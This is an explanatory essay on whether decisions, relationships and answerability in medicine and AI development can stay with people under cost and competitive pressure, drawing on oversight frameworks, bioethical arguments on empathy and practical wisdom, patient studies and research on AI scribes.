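# Can a human role be kept in AI-assisted medicine and in AI development under pressure for efficiency and competition?

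## What a reserved human role is, and the pressures on it

A reserved human role is a decision, relationship or duty that, according to a rule or moral argument, must stay with a person even where an AI system could take it over. Many ethicists, professional bodies and lawmakers hold that some judgements in patient care should be reserved, and some people make a similar claim about AI development. The main objection is practical. Hospitals, insurers, AI companies and governments often save money or gain on a competitor by removing the person from the role, so they have an ongoing reason to ignore the requirement, reduce it to a signature or repeal it.

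Suppose a patient in a busy clinic describes chest tightness to a tablet, and an assistant takes a cardiogram. Software then produces a diagnosis and a prescription, which appear on the doctor's screen above a button marked "approve", with eleven more proposals queued behind them. The doctor reads the first lines, sees nothing odd and presses the button within a few seconds. The patient's record will name the doctor as the person who decided.

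The hurry in the example is an assumption, but some clinics already divide the work roughly this way. At one in Al-Ahsa, in eastern Saudi Arabia, an AI system called Dr Hua questions patients through a tablet, analyses images that human assistants collect and proposes a treatment plan. Business Standard reported that doctors there handle emergencies and give the final sign-off but do not examine patients in routine visits. The American company Akido uses software called ScopeAI to suggest tests and prescriptions, and a physician reviews and modifies the draft plan in real time, according to Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI*. Akido says ScopeAI now reaches 100 clinics, plus virtual care and field medicine, with 1 million patients (Pennic, 2026, *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*).

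Dr Hua and ScopeAI are clinical decision support systems, meaning software whose predictions, classifications or recommendations inform diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. In both clinics, a doctor still formally makes the final decision. How much that matters depends on what the doctor's role was meant to achieve.

### What a rule can reserve

A rule may reserve the decision for a person, who picks the treatment and could have picked another. It may reserve the relationship, so that a person attends to a particular patient over time and notices what she leaves out. Or it may reserve answerability, so that a person must give reasons for a decision, take the blame if it was wrong, and put it right.

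A person can easily have one of these without the others. The hurried doctor is fully answerable, but has made the decision only in a limited sense and has no relationship with the patient. A nurse who gives drugs according to a fixed protocol may decide very little about the dose and yet be the only person on the ward who knows the patient. The wording of a reservation therefore matters, because a doctor who has never met the patient can comply with a law that reserves only "the decision".

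In *Why care resists coding*, the philosopher and medical ethicist Wagner (2026) argues that a machine cannot be the answerable party in care. Wagner sorts uses of medical AI by how they affect the clinician's role. In AI-assisted care, the software supports clinicians who remain answerable for interpreting the case and talking to the patient. In AI-mediated care, it structures or filters what passes between clinician and patient. In AI-substitutive care, it replaces some of the clinician's work with the patient.

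Wagner's examples clarify the middle category. A patient describes symptoms to a triage chatbot, which returns a risk score, a ranked list of likely conditions and an urgency category. A doctor who is short of time then starts from that summary and confirms the checklist, when she might otherwise have asked the patient to tell the story from the beginning. The doctor is still present, but the software has framed the conversation. Substitution looks more like the automated messages that a discharged patient receives through a hospital's website, which ask about pain and fever and reply with reassurance or standard advice. Such a system may well catch a warning sign, but no accountable person interprets the patient's answers unless the hospital has assigned someone to do it.

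Whether a program assists a doctor or substitutes for one depends on the workflow. The same program assists a doctor who has examined the patient and wants a second opinion, but substitutes for one who sees only its proposal.

### Before, during and after

"Human oversight" is a broader term than "human in the loop", though people use the two interchangeably. With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person has approved it. Human oversight covers any arrangement in which a person can monitor, correct or stop a system, including after it has acted.

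The doctor with the queue was giving approval before action. Supervision during action suits an automated insulin pump, which adjusts doses day and night. Nobody approves each dose, but the wearer or a clinician can watch the readings and take over. In an audit, a senior radiologist might review last month's brain scans for bleeds that the software missed. An audit comes too late for the patient whose bleed it finds, but it can protect later patients and reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as a higher miss rate in one age group.

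Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, that effective oversight often needs at least three layers of people. In their radiology examples, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance after release, and retrains the model when its performance declines. A hospital compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. The layers depend on one another because a radiologist who overrides the same mistake every week cannot repair the software. She will go on overriding it unless someone in another layer receives the complaint and has the authority to act on it. Rules that make the approving doctor the only safeguard do not account for this dependence.

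### What an overseer needs

A person placed at one of these points may not be able to do anything there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and holds that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power means that the overseer's action can change the outcome. A doctor lacks it if her "reject" button only adds a note to the file and the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a pseudo-option and distinguish it from options that are real but unattractive. A doctor who can cancel the order, but only by filling out a long form and annoying her manager, therefore has causal power.

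Epistemic access is knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would lead to. Suppose the patient with the tight chest also has a swollen calf, which would make a doctor think of a blood clot, but the software's summary omits it. A doctor who sees only the summary has no reason to hesitate. Even when the swelling is on the screen, time pressure can lead the doctor to overlook it, and so can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task, reduces epistemic access more slowly. A radiologist who has stopped reading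 scans unaided may eventually be unable to tell when the software has misread one.

Self-control, the third condition, is the ability to settle on a course of action and follow it through. A junior doctor at the end of a night shift may have the authority to reject a plan and the facts to judge it, yet approve it because she is half asleep. Boredom can also undermine self-control. If the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues attribute the failure to the job and do not expect the overseer to overcome it by willpower.

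The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A doctor whose bonus depends on how many plans she clears in an hour has a reason to approve whatever is in them, and Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. Making overseers answerable can also weaken their intention to reduce risk. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, since agreeing with the machine requires no explanation.

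Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome when she has all three of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the doctor with the queue had a few seconds and an incomplete summary, she was perhaps not morally responsible for the prescription, although the record would list it as hers and a court would quite possibly treat it that way. Gaube and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which organisations give overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and the overseers become scapegoats for designers or managers. There is some evidence that people in this position sense that they lack those means. In an oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link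 between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding is only suggestive for medicine, because overseeing a drone differs greatly from treating a patient.

The four conditions are a definition, and a hospital could not run them as a test. "Sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are deliberately loose terms, because overseeing a cancer diagnosis takes more than overseeing a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much effectiveness a given setting requires. The conditions concern only the overseer's effect on risk. Someone who met all four from an office in another city, without ever speaking to a patient, would protect the decision but do nothing for the relationship with the patient.

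Sterz and colleagues report another awkward feature of this arrangement, which earlier critics had pointed out. A hospital typically buys such software because it does something better than doctors do, and then appoints a doctor to correct it. This makes sense if the doctor has something the software lacks, such as a feel for unusual cases, or if the hospital wants somebody answerable and doesn't expect the doctor to improve accuracy much. These two jobs require different amounts of the doctor's time.

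### The corresponding roles in AI development

People who want to reserve a human role in AI development usually mean one of three tasks. The first is choosing the values a system acts on, which includes deciding what a chatbot should do when a distressed user asks about a lethal dose. Developers can already have a model draft such rules and grade other models' answers against them. The second is judging whether a system is safe enough to release. The third is directing research, which means deciding which ideas to try and which results to believe.

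By its own account in September 2026, OpenAI still leaves much of this role to people, who choose the research aims, decide which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. Fortune (2026) reported from the same announcement that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Anthropic's own account, *When AI builds itself*, says that humans once drove every step of AI development and that the company now delegates a growing share of it to AI systems.

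The four conditions apply to AI development with little change. A research manager who signs off on dozens of experiments designed and run by software agents needs epistemic access just as a doctor does, and can lose it in the same way. The scale of the decisions differs, however. A doctor approves many small proposals, each for one patient. A laboratory releases major models only occasionally and can give each one weeks of human attention, but a bad choice of the model's values affects every user at once. Directing research is closer to the doctor's case because it consists mostly of small judgements, and more agents mean more of them.

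### How a reservation fails

The cost per decision is the most obvious threat to a reserved human role. Suppose a careful review of a proposed treatment takes five minutes and the software makes a serious mistake once in a hundred proposals. A doctor who catches every mistake then spends an average of 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, for each one. If the software improves until it makes a serious mistake only once in a thousand proposals, she spends about 83 hours for each one. As the software improves, the reviewer's salary becomes harder to justify, and she has fewer mistakes to find, which makes it harder to stay alert.

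People who review an AI system's work can feel time pressure. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had marked student tests. In each exercise they had 20 minutes to oversee the marking of 82 answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

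Requiring doctors to review AI's work can reduce profit, and where doctors are scarce, it also leaves them less time for other patients. Trump administration officials cite the shortage of rural doctors, among other things, as they prepare the way for AI that diagnoses and prescribes with limited or no human oversight, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Anyone who argues for reserving the role has to address what happens to patients who have no doctor to see.

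Reserving a role for humans can put an organisation at a competitive disadvantage even if it can afford to do so. If one hospital reviews every plan properly and its neighbour does not, the neighbour can offer insurers a lower price. In race dynamics, each competitor drops a precaution for fear of losing to others who drop it, though all would prefer that everyone kept it. Hospitals caught in such a race ought to welcome an enforceable law that binds the whole industry. A hospital that would abolish the review even without competitors is just cutting costs, and it will resist such a law. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily halting development of the most capable AI systems. That position at least fits a company in a race, since a company that did not fear losing ground could slow down alone.

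Finally, outsiders may be unable to tell whether people are actually performing the role reserved for them. A signature looks the same whether the reviewer thought for five minutes or five seconds. Nominal review is human approval that satisfies a rule on paper but has no real chance of changing the decision. Obvious statistics, such as how often doctors override the software, do not reliably reveal it. If they override it in one case out of 200, the software may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading. Timing each review helps somewhat, and planting known errors to see who catches them would help more, but a hospital has to want to find out. Regulators are not in a much better position, since Gaube and colleagues consider it difficult to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria.

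If inspectors can tell a doctor's real review from a nominal one, a hospital that finds the review too expensive has to ask for a change in the rule requiring it, and others can argue against the change. Otherwise, the hospital can leave the rule in place and give the doctor less time for the review.

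## Arguments that some clinical judgement and care must stay human

Anyone defending a role reserved for humans that a hospital would rather drop has to explain why a person should fill it. Saying that doctors are more accurate is a poor explanation, because it will no longer be true once the software catches up. Bioethicists have looked for reasons that would hold even if the software were very good. They have argued that it cannot empathize with a patient, answer for what it does, or judge which treatment is right for a particular person.

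### Empathy

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make the boldest claim, that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They accept that AI has enormous potential in diagnosis and managing resources. Their objection concerns the part of medicine where a clinician's empathy improves results, and they think no advance in engineering will overcome this objection.

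Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels, emotional empathy is feeling something in response, and motivational empathy is the concern that leads to an offer of help. Montemayor and colleagues use "clinical empathy" to mean that clinicians let their own emotional response guide them in imagining what a moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, is like for a particular patient.

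Proponents of keeping care human cite studies suggesting that a doctor's empathy has practical benefits. Patients often hint at a worry first, perhaps by saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor has taken it in. What they add can change the diagnosis, for instance by revealing whether exhaustion led to depression or the other way round. Patients also follow only about half of medical recommendations. The best predictor of whether they follow them is trust in the physician, which depends heavily on whether the physician seems worried on hearing something worrying. Patients who sensed empathy when they were told they had cancer later sought treatment and support more actively.

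Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. These benefits depend on the patient's feeling that someone is paying attention to her and worrying about her.
2. To empathise, one must resonate emotionally with the patient and attend to her out of a wish to help.
3. AI systems can do neither, and only infer a patient's state from outward signs.
4. AI systems therefore cannot empathise, and can at most give patients the impression of empathy.
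5. Giving that impression misleads patients, and in time it erodes the expectation that suffering will meet with a human response.
6. Clinics should therefore not use simulated empathy in place of a clinician's.

The third step draws on Wittgenstein. People don't learn that they are sad by noticing that their own heads are hanging, so they don't empathise by comparing someone else's hanging head with a record of their own. On this view, software can only make such comparisons. It may still identify what the patient needs, but Montemayor and colleagues regard that success as accidental, because the system wasn't attending to the patient out of a wish to help.

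Montemayor and colleagues say their argument does not depend on machines lacking inner experience. They hold that the patient has to feel something, but the person giving empathy need not be in any particular felt state as long as her attention follows the patient's emotional shifts. They think the argument would hold even against a conscious silicon machine, because it would still lack the social and emotional motive.

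This makes the argument harder to refute by building a better machine, but it also weakens its link to the clinical evidence. The cited studies link better outcomes to patients' *perception* of empathy. They don't show that a doctor who feels concern achieves more than one who only conveys it well, or what would happen if patients found a machine convincing. Even if AI cannot truly empathise, patients could still see these benefits.

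The argument therefore depends largely on the moral objection in the fifth step. That objection is strongest when the patient is deceived about what she is talking to. Someone with mild dementia might take a companion program for a friend and feel less lonely, but Montemayor and colleagues would still prefer supervised visits with real pets. For a competent patient who knows that she is using software, they allow that something like a smart journal that gives feedback on her feelings could be acceptable, but they object to calling it empathy. Health systems are under financial pressure to pay for fewer hours of human attention, and the label could help them lower patients' expectations. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how hospitals behave, so it is no longer an obstacle "in principle".

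Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask what expressions of empathy do for the recipient, rather than whether a machine can empathise. They cite evidence that people disclose more to virtual agents because they are less afraid of judgement, and that people feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. When they tried ChatGPT themselves, its expressions of concern did not wane, and it did not favour one ethnic or religious group over another, but informal trials by four academics are weak evidence. The point about judgement has some support in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI. One participant reported keeping things from human doctors for fear of being judged, though another found some subjects hard to talk about because of past trauma.

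The definition of empathy is also disputed. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a research review, objects that "AI cannot feel" sets a higher standard than health care normally applies. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which software could plausibly do. On that definition, the second step of the argument is false. A defender can answer that the definition omits the part of empathy patients care about most, but that reply depends on evidence about what patients value.

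In the best-known study on this, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with those of verified physicians. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, licensed health professionals rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and bedside manner. But the raters were not the people who had asked the questions, and Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the recipients' reactions matter more. Written replies to strangers are also poor evidence of how doctors treat patients in person.

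When researchers do ask recipients, the results are less favorable to chatbots. Wagner cites work by Seitz in which people found health chatbots that simulated empathy warmer but less authentic, which reduced their trust and willingness to engage. Comparable expressions from people did not cause the same distrust. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* offers the explanation that a chatbot claiming to share someone's sorrow is telling her something untrue. Another possible reason is that a patient feels cared for partly because someone with other things to do made the effort to spend time on her, whereas a program has no other demands on its time. Inzlicht and colleagues treat the importance of effort as an open question. They also worry that people who get used to inexhaustible sympathy from chatbots will find human sympathy disappointing.

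The argument is probably strongest in the settings that *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) identifies, psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health. It has very little force for pill reminders. It also rests on comparing software with an attentive clinician, whom many patients don't have. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* found worries about missing empathy or humanness in 29 of the 101 articles it reviewed, but one of those articles also pointed out that clinicians differ in how well they pick up subtle signs, and that AI might even out the differences.

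### Answerability

Wagner's argument would survive a chatbot that every patient found kind. On Wagner's account, care involves responding to a patient's needs as they arise, attending to her as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets, ranks and meets those needs. One can care *about* a great many people from a distance. Caring *for* someone is a continuing practice in which she can object, and the carer has to respond. The argument can then go:

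1. Caring for a patient includes answering to her for one's reading of her needs, revising it when it is wrong, and repairing the trust that the mistake cost.
2. Software cannot answer for anything, because it cannot acknowledge a reason, accept blame or feel remorse.
3. If software takes over a clinician's work with a patient, that part of caring disappears unless some person takes it on.
4. If hospitals do this routinely, patients and staff will come to accept a correctly followed procedure as good care.
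5. Hospitals may therefore use AI to assist an answerable clinician, but should not use it to replace one, especially where patients are vulnerable or dependent.

Wagner calls the lowered standard in the fourth step "procedural adequacy". Suppose a discharged patient tells the hospital's automated messaging system that she is managing, and it reassures her. In fact she is barely eating and does not want to bother anyone. The system did everything its designers required, so she would find it hard even to say what went wrong. A nurse who missed the same thing would have failed at something her profession recognises as her job. Wagner does not measure this shift in standards, so it remains a forecast. But it is easy to believe one mechanism Wagner mentions, that clinicians who hold fewer such conversations become less skilled at them.

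Wagner illustrates care with research on touch. A 2020 review by Eckstein and colleagues covered more than 150 studies and found that touch reliably reduced stress responses. Holding hands while waiting for pain made the experience less unpleasant, and people found a close partner's hand more relaxing than a rubber one. They also rated human touch as more comforting than a robot's, even when the physical stimulation was identical. In one experiment, Nao, a small humanoid robot, touched people on the shoulder during a stressful video. Their heart rates were lower than those of a comparison group, but their cortisol (a stress hormone), skin conductance and reported distress did not differ significantly. Up to 36% were uncomfortable with the robot's touch or would have preferred none.

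During the COVID-19 pandemic, intensive care staff placed latex gloves filled with warm water in the hands of isolated patients. Karaman and colleagues reported that the patients had higher oxygen saturation and lower blood pressure afterwards, but did not compare the glove with a human hand. Some of the physical benefit of touch apparently does not require a carer.

Wagner is cautious about what this shows. The studies do not show that only human touch helps, and they test substitutes for touch, not medical AI. Touch from a professional can also feel intrusive or controlling, depending on consent and circumstances. In addition, the partner whose hand comforts a frightened patient is not answerable for her treatment. If the effect of a touch depends on its source, that supports the value of a relationship, but it is much weaker evidence that the person in the relationship must also be the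 one who takes the blame.

A hospital could accept that somebody must be answerable and still deny that this requires a clinician in every case. It can explain its discharge procedure, compensate a patient whom the procedure harmed, and change it for the next one. Similarly, a patient with a faulty insulin pump can complain to the manufacturer and the clinic. On this view, the automated messages are acceptable as long as the hospital takes responsibility for them. Wagner leaves some room for this reply by asking hospitals to keep human answerability clear in their governance and workflow, without demanding a human decision about every message. But a complaints office acts only after harm has happened, so it cannot notice on the third day after discharge that a patient's cheerful answers are out of character.

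### The responsibility gap

The institutional reply also has to deal with what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, describe it as arising when clinicians can no longer predict what an AI system will do, and so cannot fairly bear moral responsibility for it, but everyone still holds them responsible. The doctor with the queue of proposals is in much the same position. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues report that most clinicians and patients think clinicians should remain accountable for AI's errors.

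Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that opacity makes an AI model different from another member of a medical team. They are answering the objection that medicine shared responsibility among many people long before AI, so adding software changes little. When a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a pharmacist share a decision, each can explain what she contributed and why, and the others can question or overrule her. If an opaque model largely determined the decision, none of the people involved can reconstruct how it did so.

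The contrast is real, but they perhaps draw it too sharply. They concede that clinicians rely on rules of thumb and suffer from bias and fatigue, so a doctor's account of her own reasoning may leave out some of what influenced her. Doctors also prescribe treatments they do not fully understand. It is more useful to distinguish between the things an answerable party owes, such as compensation and an explanation. A law could require the hospital to pay whenever its software harms a patient, whether or not anyone can explain the error. That would settle who must compensate the patient, but it would not give her an explanation of what happened.

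Wagner reports Grote and Berens's concern that doctors will follow software for legal protection and not because they believe it. A doctor might have less reason to do that if she knew the hospital would bear the cost of an honest disagreement with the software. Leaving all the blame with her satisfies a demand for a responsible human but may make her judgement worse.

### Practical wisdom

Omeljančiuk and colleagues base their main argument on the work of the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino. He held that a clinician must work out what can be wrong with the patient, then what can be done, and finally what *should* be done for her. AI systems already help with diagnosis and listing treatments, but deciding what should be done requires phronesis. This is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to find the right action in a particular case when general rules conflict or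 don't cover it.

*Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (Maris, Koçar and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with dangerous heart rhythms. Beta-blockers reduced her risk but left her too tired to function at home with her family. The alternative was an implanted defibrillator, which can shock the heart out of a deadly rhythm. She may not have formally qualified for one, and about one patient in ten has at least one serious complication after the operation. Software could have estimated her risk under each option, but whether relief from exhaustion was worth the risk of surgery depended on what she wanted her life to be like. She and her cardiologist chose the implant together.

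According to one argument, deciding what should be done for a patient means weighing the evidence against that patient's values and taking responsibility for the result, which only a moral agent can do. Moral agents, as Pellegrino defines them, understand moral norms, act consciously and can assume responsibility. AI systems do not meet these conditions, so on this argument the decision belongs to the clinician in conversation with the patient.

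To protect that conversation, Omeljančiuk and colleagues ask for "meaningful human control", by which they mean the institutional conditions that let clinicians exercise judgement. They propose five requirements:

1. *Primacy of clinical judgement.* A clinician may set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the circumstances or her own assessment.
2. *Prohibition of forced automation.* Rejecting an output must be as easy as accepting it. A radiology program fails if it moves to the next scan on "accept" but demands a justification for "reject".
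3. *Traceability and explainability.* The clinician must know enough to recognise when an output does not fit her patient, including how the system tends to fail and which populations its training data came from.
4. *Transparency towards patients.* Patients should know that AI is contributing to their care, and with what purpose, risks and limitations.
5. *Retaining clinical authority.* Clinicians choose which of the hospital's tools to use in a given case, and a patient's right to refuse treatment does not extend to vetoing the tool.

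The ban on forced automation is stricter than the definition from Sterz and colleagues, who count rejection as a real option even when it is laborious. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would say that the extra work has already biased the decision, and they are probably right about a doctor with more patients waiting. The fifth requirement is harder to accept. It usefully protects the clinician from her employer, but it also protects her from a patient who does not want AI involved. Patients in focus groups that Wagner cites wanted to be able to opt out.

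A more serious objection is that if software makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, a doctor who ignores it harms some of her patients for the sake of her own independence. Omeljančiuk and colleagues largely agree. They think a doctor fails professionally if she declines, without justification, to use a tool that evidence shows reduces error. But they hold that her duty is to consult the tool, not to defer to it, because an accurate prediction does not settle what is right for a particular patient.

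That works well for the woman with the defibrillator, but less well for a scan that may show a bleed in the brain. The patient's values have no bearing on whether blood is there, and if doctors who override the software are wrong more often than right, letting them override it leads to avoidable deaths. Experiments can test whether they are. In Pellegrino's division, the scan falls under the question of what can be wrong, which the argument from practical wisdom does not reserve for humans. The first requirement still gives the radiologist the final word on it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues can defend this by saying that she must read the image against the patient's history, and sometimes that will matter. But their defence then depends on her having more information than the software, and better software could remove that advantage.

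It is also unclear why the third question needs a clinician, since the values in question are the patient's. A well-informed person could read the predicted risks and choose for herself. Pellegrino would answer that illness damages the capacities she would need, including her freedom and her ability to determine her own life, so she depends on somebody who has publicly committed to her good. This argument is persuasive when a frightened patient is deciding about surgery, but less so when a healthy adult wants to renew a prescription she has taken for years.

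### What patients say

Maris and colleagues interviewed 24 people, 15 in the Netherlands and 9 in Germany, who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that put them at risk of sudden death. The interviews covered four scenarios that gave AI a growing role in deciding who should get a defibrillator. Most participants saw AI-based risk prediction as the doctor's concern and expected it to change little for them. They became uneasy once AI took an active part in the decision. The final scenario had no doctor in the consulting room, and all participants found that unacceptable.

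Their reasons overlap with all three philosophical arguments. They wanted a human to remain responsible for the final decision and to fit the result to their lives. Many spoke of a "human touch", by which they meant compassionate care that takes account of a patient's state of mind. One man didn't dispute his first cardiologist's factual judgement, but he changed cardiologists because she told him he needn't worry now that he had the implant, although he was still worrying.

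The same patients also saw weaknesses in doctors. Several thought that AI could correct for a cardiologist's fatigue or personal opinions. The woman who had struggled with beta-blockers said that a computer recommending the implant would have spared her some doubt, as long as she kept a say. One participant half-joked that if consultations got any worse, he would rather talk to a computer for an hour. Maris and colleagues recruited the 24 participants largely through patient associations and heart foundations, and all volunteered, so their unanimous view may not extend to patients with less interest in the subject.

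A larger American study had a similar result. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026) report on five online deliberations held in Michigan in 2024 with 159 people. Each lasted five and a half hours and included talks by experts, so the answers were better informed than those in an ordinary survey. Participants hoped for quicker diagnoses and shorter waits, but they wanted AI to assist clinicians without replacing them, and wanted patients and their clinicians to make the final decisions. The sample was 65% female, and Ryan and colleagues do not claim that it represents the public. In addition, 47% of participants worked in health care, so they know the work, but some may also have been defending their jobs.

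Wagner cites a 2021 experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who randomly assigned patients to scenarios with in-person care, AI-assisted care under a physician's oversight, or AI alone. Trust, satisfaction and willingness to return were significantly lower with AI alone than in either of the other groups. But patients may want a doctor to oversee the AI and still trust her less for using it. In a study by Zondag and colleagues, patients who read descriptions of high-risk medical encounters had less trust in physicians who relied on AI decision support.

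Almost all of this evidence concerns hypothetical care. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people grew more open to advice from AI after good experiences with it, so preferences for human doctors may weaken. Researchers also often ask about an easier choice than the one patients face. Few people would choose a chatbot over a doctor who has time for them, but some patients have to choose between a chatbot today and a doctor in several months. These preferences are a good reason to let patients ask for a human doctor, but a much weaker reason to forbid AI-only care for someone who wants it.

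### What each argument would reserve

The argument from empathy supports keeping a human relationship in care, but it has little bearing on who makes the decisions. Suppose a cardiology department that has to save money on patients who may need a defibrillator let software choose the treatment and paid a nurse to spend an hour with each patient before and after the operation. Montemayor and colleagues would have little to object to, because a person would be there to hear the patient's fears. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would object strongly, because nobody would have asked whether the operation was right for that patient.

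The department could instead have a different cardiologist at each visit spend fifteen minutes discussing the software's prediction with the patient and agreeing on the treatment with her. Humans would still make the decision, and this may satisfy Pellegrino if the doctor asks the right questions. But it provides much less of what Wagner means by care, because no one sees the patient over enough visits to notice that an earlier reading of her needs was mistaken.

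Or software could send the patient its recommendation directly, while the hospital accepted liability for errors, investigated complaints and paid compensation. This would satisfy the institutional version of answerability, which requires only that some party be responsible. It would also take the least staff time, and the hospital could truthfully tell its regulator that it remained responsible for every patient. But the patients whom Maris and colleagues interviewed rejected an arrangement much like this one.

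## The economic objection and the time saved by AI note-taking

Attending to patients takes staff time, which a department short of money most wants to save. Some advocates of medical AI expect the software itself to relieve the shortage of time. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the best-known case for this in *Deep Medicine* (2019). He thought AI would take over many of a doctor's everyday tasks, and that its greatest benefit, above fewer errors or even a cure for cancer, would be more time for doctors and patients to talk.

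If Topol is right, hospitals can pursue efficiency and keep the human role too. The philosophers Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) reply in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?* that he describes what AI makes possible but neglects what hospitals are likely to do with it.

### Why the time might not reach the patient

Employers often decide how many patients doctors see in a day, and a hospital that earns money on each visit has a reason to fill a free half-hour with another one. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that public ownership changes this much, and they expect public services to use AI to treat more people per day, with no more time for each. Public hospitals also have to hold down costs, and they have a better reason than profit to add appointments, because people are waiting to be seen.

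Topol also led a review for Britain's National Health Service, which made a similar promise of "the gift of time". Kerasidou (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*, considers this promise alongside the service's recent history. Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, recalled huge pressure there to balance the books and raise productivity. Kerasidou's own research in English emergency departments found that pressure to meet targets left doctors and nurses less able to practise empathetic care, although these hospitals, like Mid Staffordshire, had no shareholders.

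Measurement adds to the pressure because a manager can easily count the minutes per patient and try to improve the figure. It is much harder to record whether a patient felt able to mention what was really worrying her, so even a well-meaning manager will tend to neglect it.

Topol warned that hospitals could use the efficiency to make clinicians work harder, and wrote that returning the time to patients would take "human activism", especially from clinicians. Sparrow and Hatherley share the hope, but they think AI will weaken the profession just when it needs to fight. AI is likely to make redundant some of the skills that doctors spent years learning and base their professional identity on. It may break complex work into pieces that people with less training can do, and it shifts authority from staff on the ward to the people who manage and design the computer systems. Researchers were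 already working on AI that monitors doctors' performance. People who fear for their jobs and feel watched at work are badly placed to win political battles. American doctors had also lost earlier battles, over managed care's cost controls in the 1990s and then over clumsy electronic records.

AI also creates work. When electronic records made it easier to enter data, hospitals asked for more data, and Sparrow and Hatherley expect AI to have the same effect. Someone must supervise the software too, and a doctor who checks its outputs properly has less attention left for the patient. If she accepts the outputs without checking them, patients may come to see her as the software's assistant and find it hard to believe that she is caring for them. Something can be lost even when the software does a task well, because a doctor's routine questions can lead to conversation about other things.

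Part of this argument is out of date. In 2020 Sparrow and Hatherley regarded extracting the meaning of a real consultation as a formidable challenge, and they expected people to go on supplying AI with its data. Software now drafts usable notes from a recording. The claim about who gets the saved time doesn't depend on the outdated part, and it becomes more pressing as the software improves.

### What a clinic could do with two minutes

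Suppose a doctor sees 16 patients a day and software saves her 2 minutes on each, or 32 minutes in total. The clinic can book two more 16-minute visits, let every visit run 2 minutes longer, or let her go home about half an hour earlier.

How an insurer pays a clinic affects whether the clinic uses the time saved for more visits or longer ones. If the insurer pays $100 a visit, two more visits a day bring in an extra $200, or $44,000 over a year of 220 working days, while longer visits bring in no extra money.

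Now suppose the insurer pays $400 a year for each enrolled patient, however often she comes. An extra visit from an existing patient earns nothing, while two more minutes of conversation may pay for themselves if they spare her a return visit. This gives the clinic more reason to use the saved time as Topol hopes, but it can also use that time to enrol more people. If patients come four times a year on average, the time for 440 extra visits is enough for 110 new patients, who bring in the same $44,000. Payment per patient therefore favours longer visits only where something stops the list from growing, such as a legal cap or a lack of people to enrol.

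Longer visits aren't obviously the better choice, either. Two more minutes may be enough for a patient who has hinted at a worry to say what it is. But two extra visits let a doctor see two people who would otherwise have waited, and in a town where the wait is several months, a conscientious doctor might well prefer the extra visits.

### What the studies of AI scribes found

AI scribes offer a first test of the prediction. A scribe records the consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician checks and signs. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, is the most extensive study so far. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions and compares changes in the working patterns of the 1,809 who received access to a scribe with changes among those who did not.

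Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per 8 hours of scheduled patient time, a drop of 10%. Their total time in the electronic record fell by about 13 minutes, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. They saw about half a patient more per week. The 32 minutes in the example above are twice what the average adopter saved. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes and saw one more patient a week, but only about a third of adopters used it that often.

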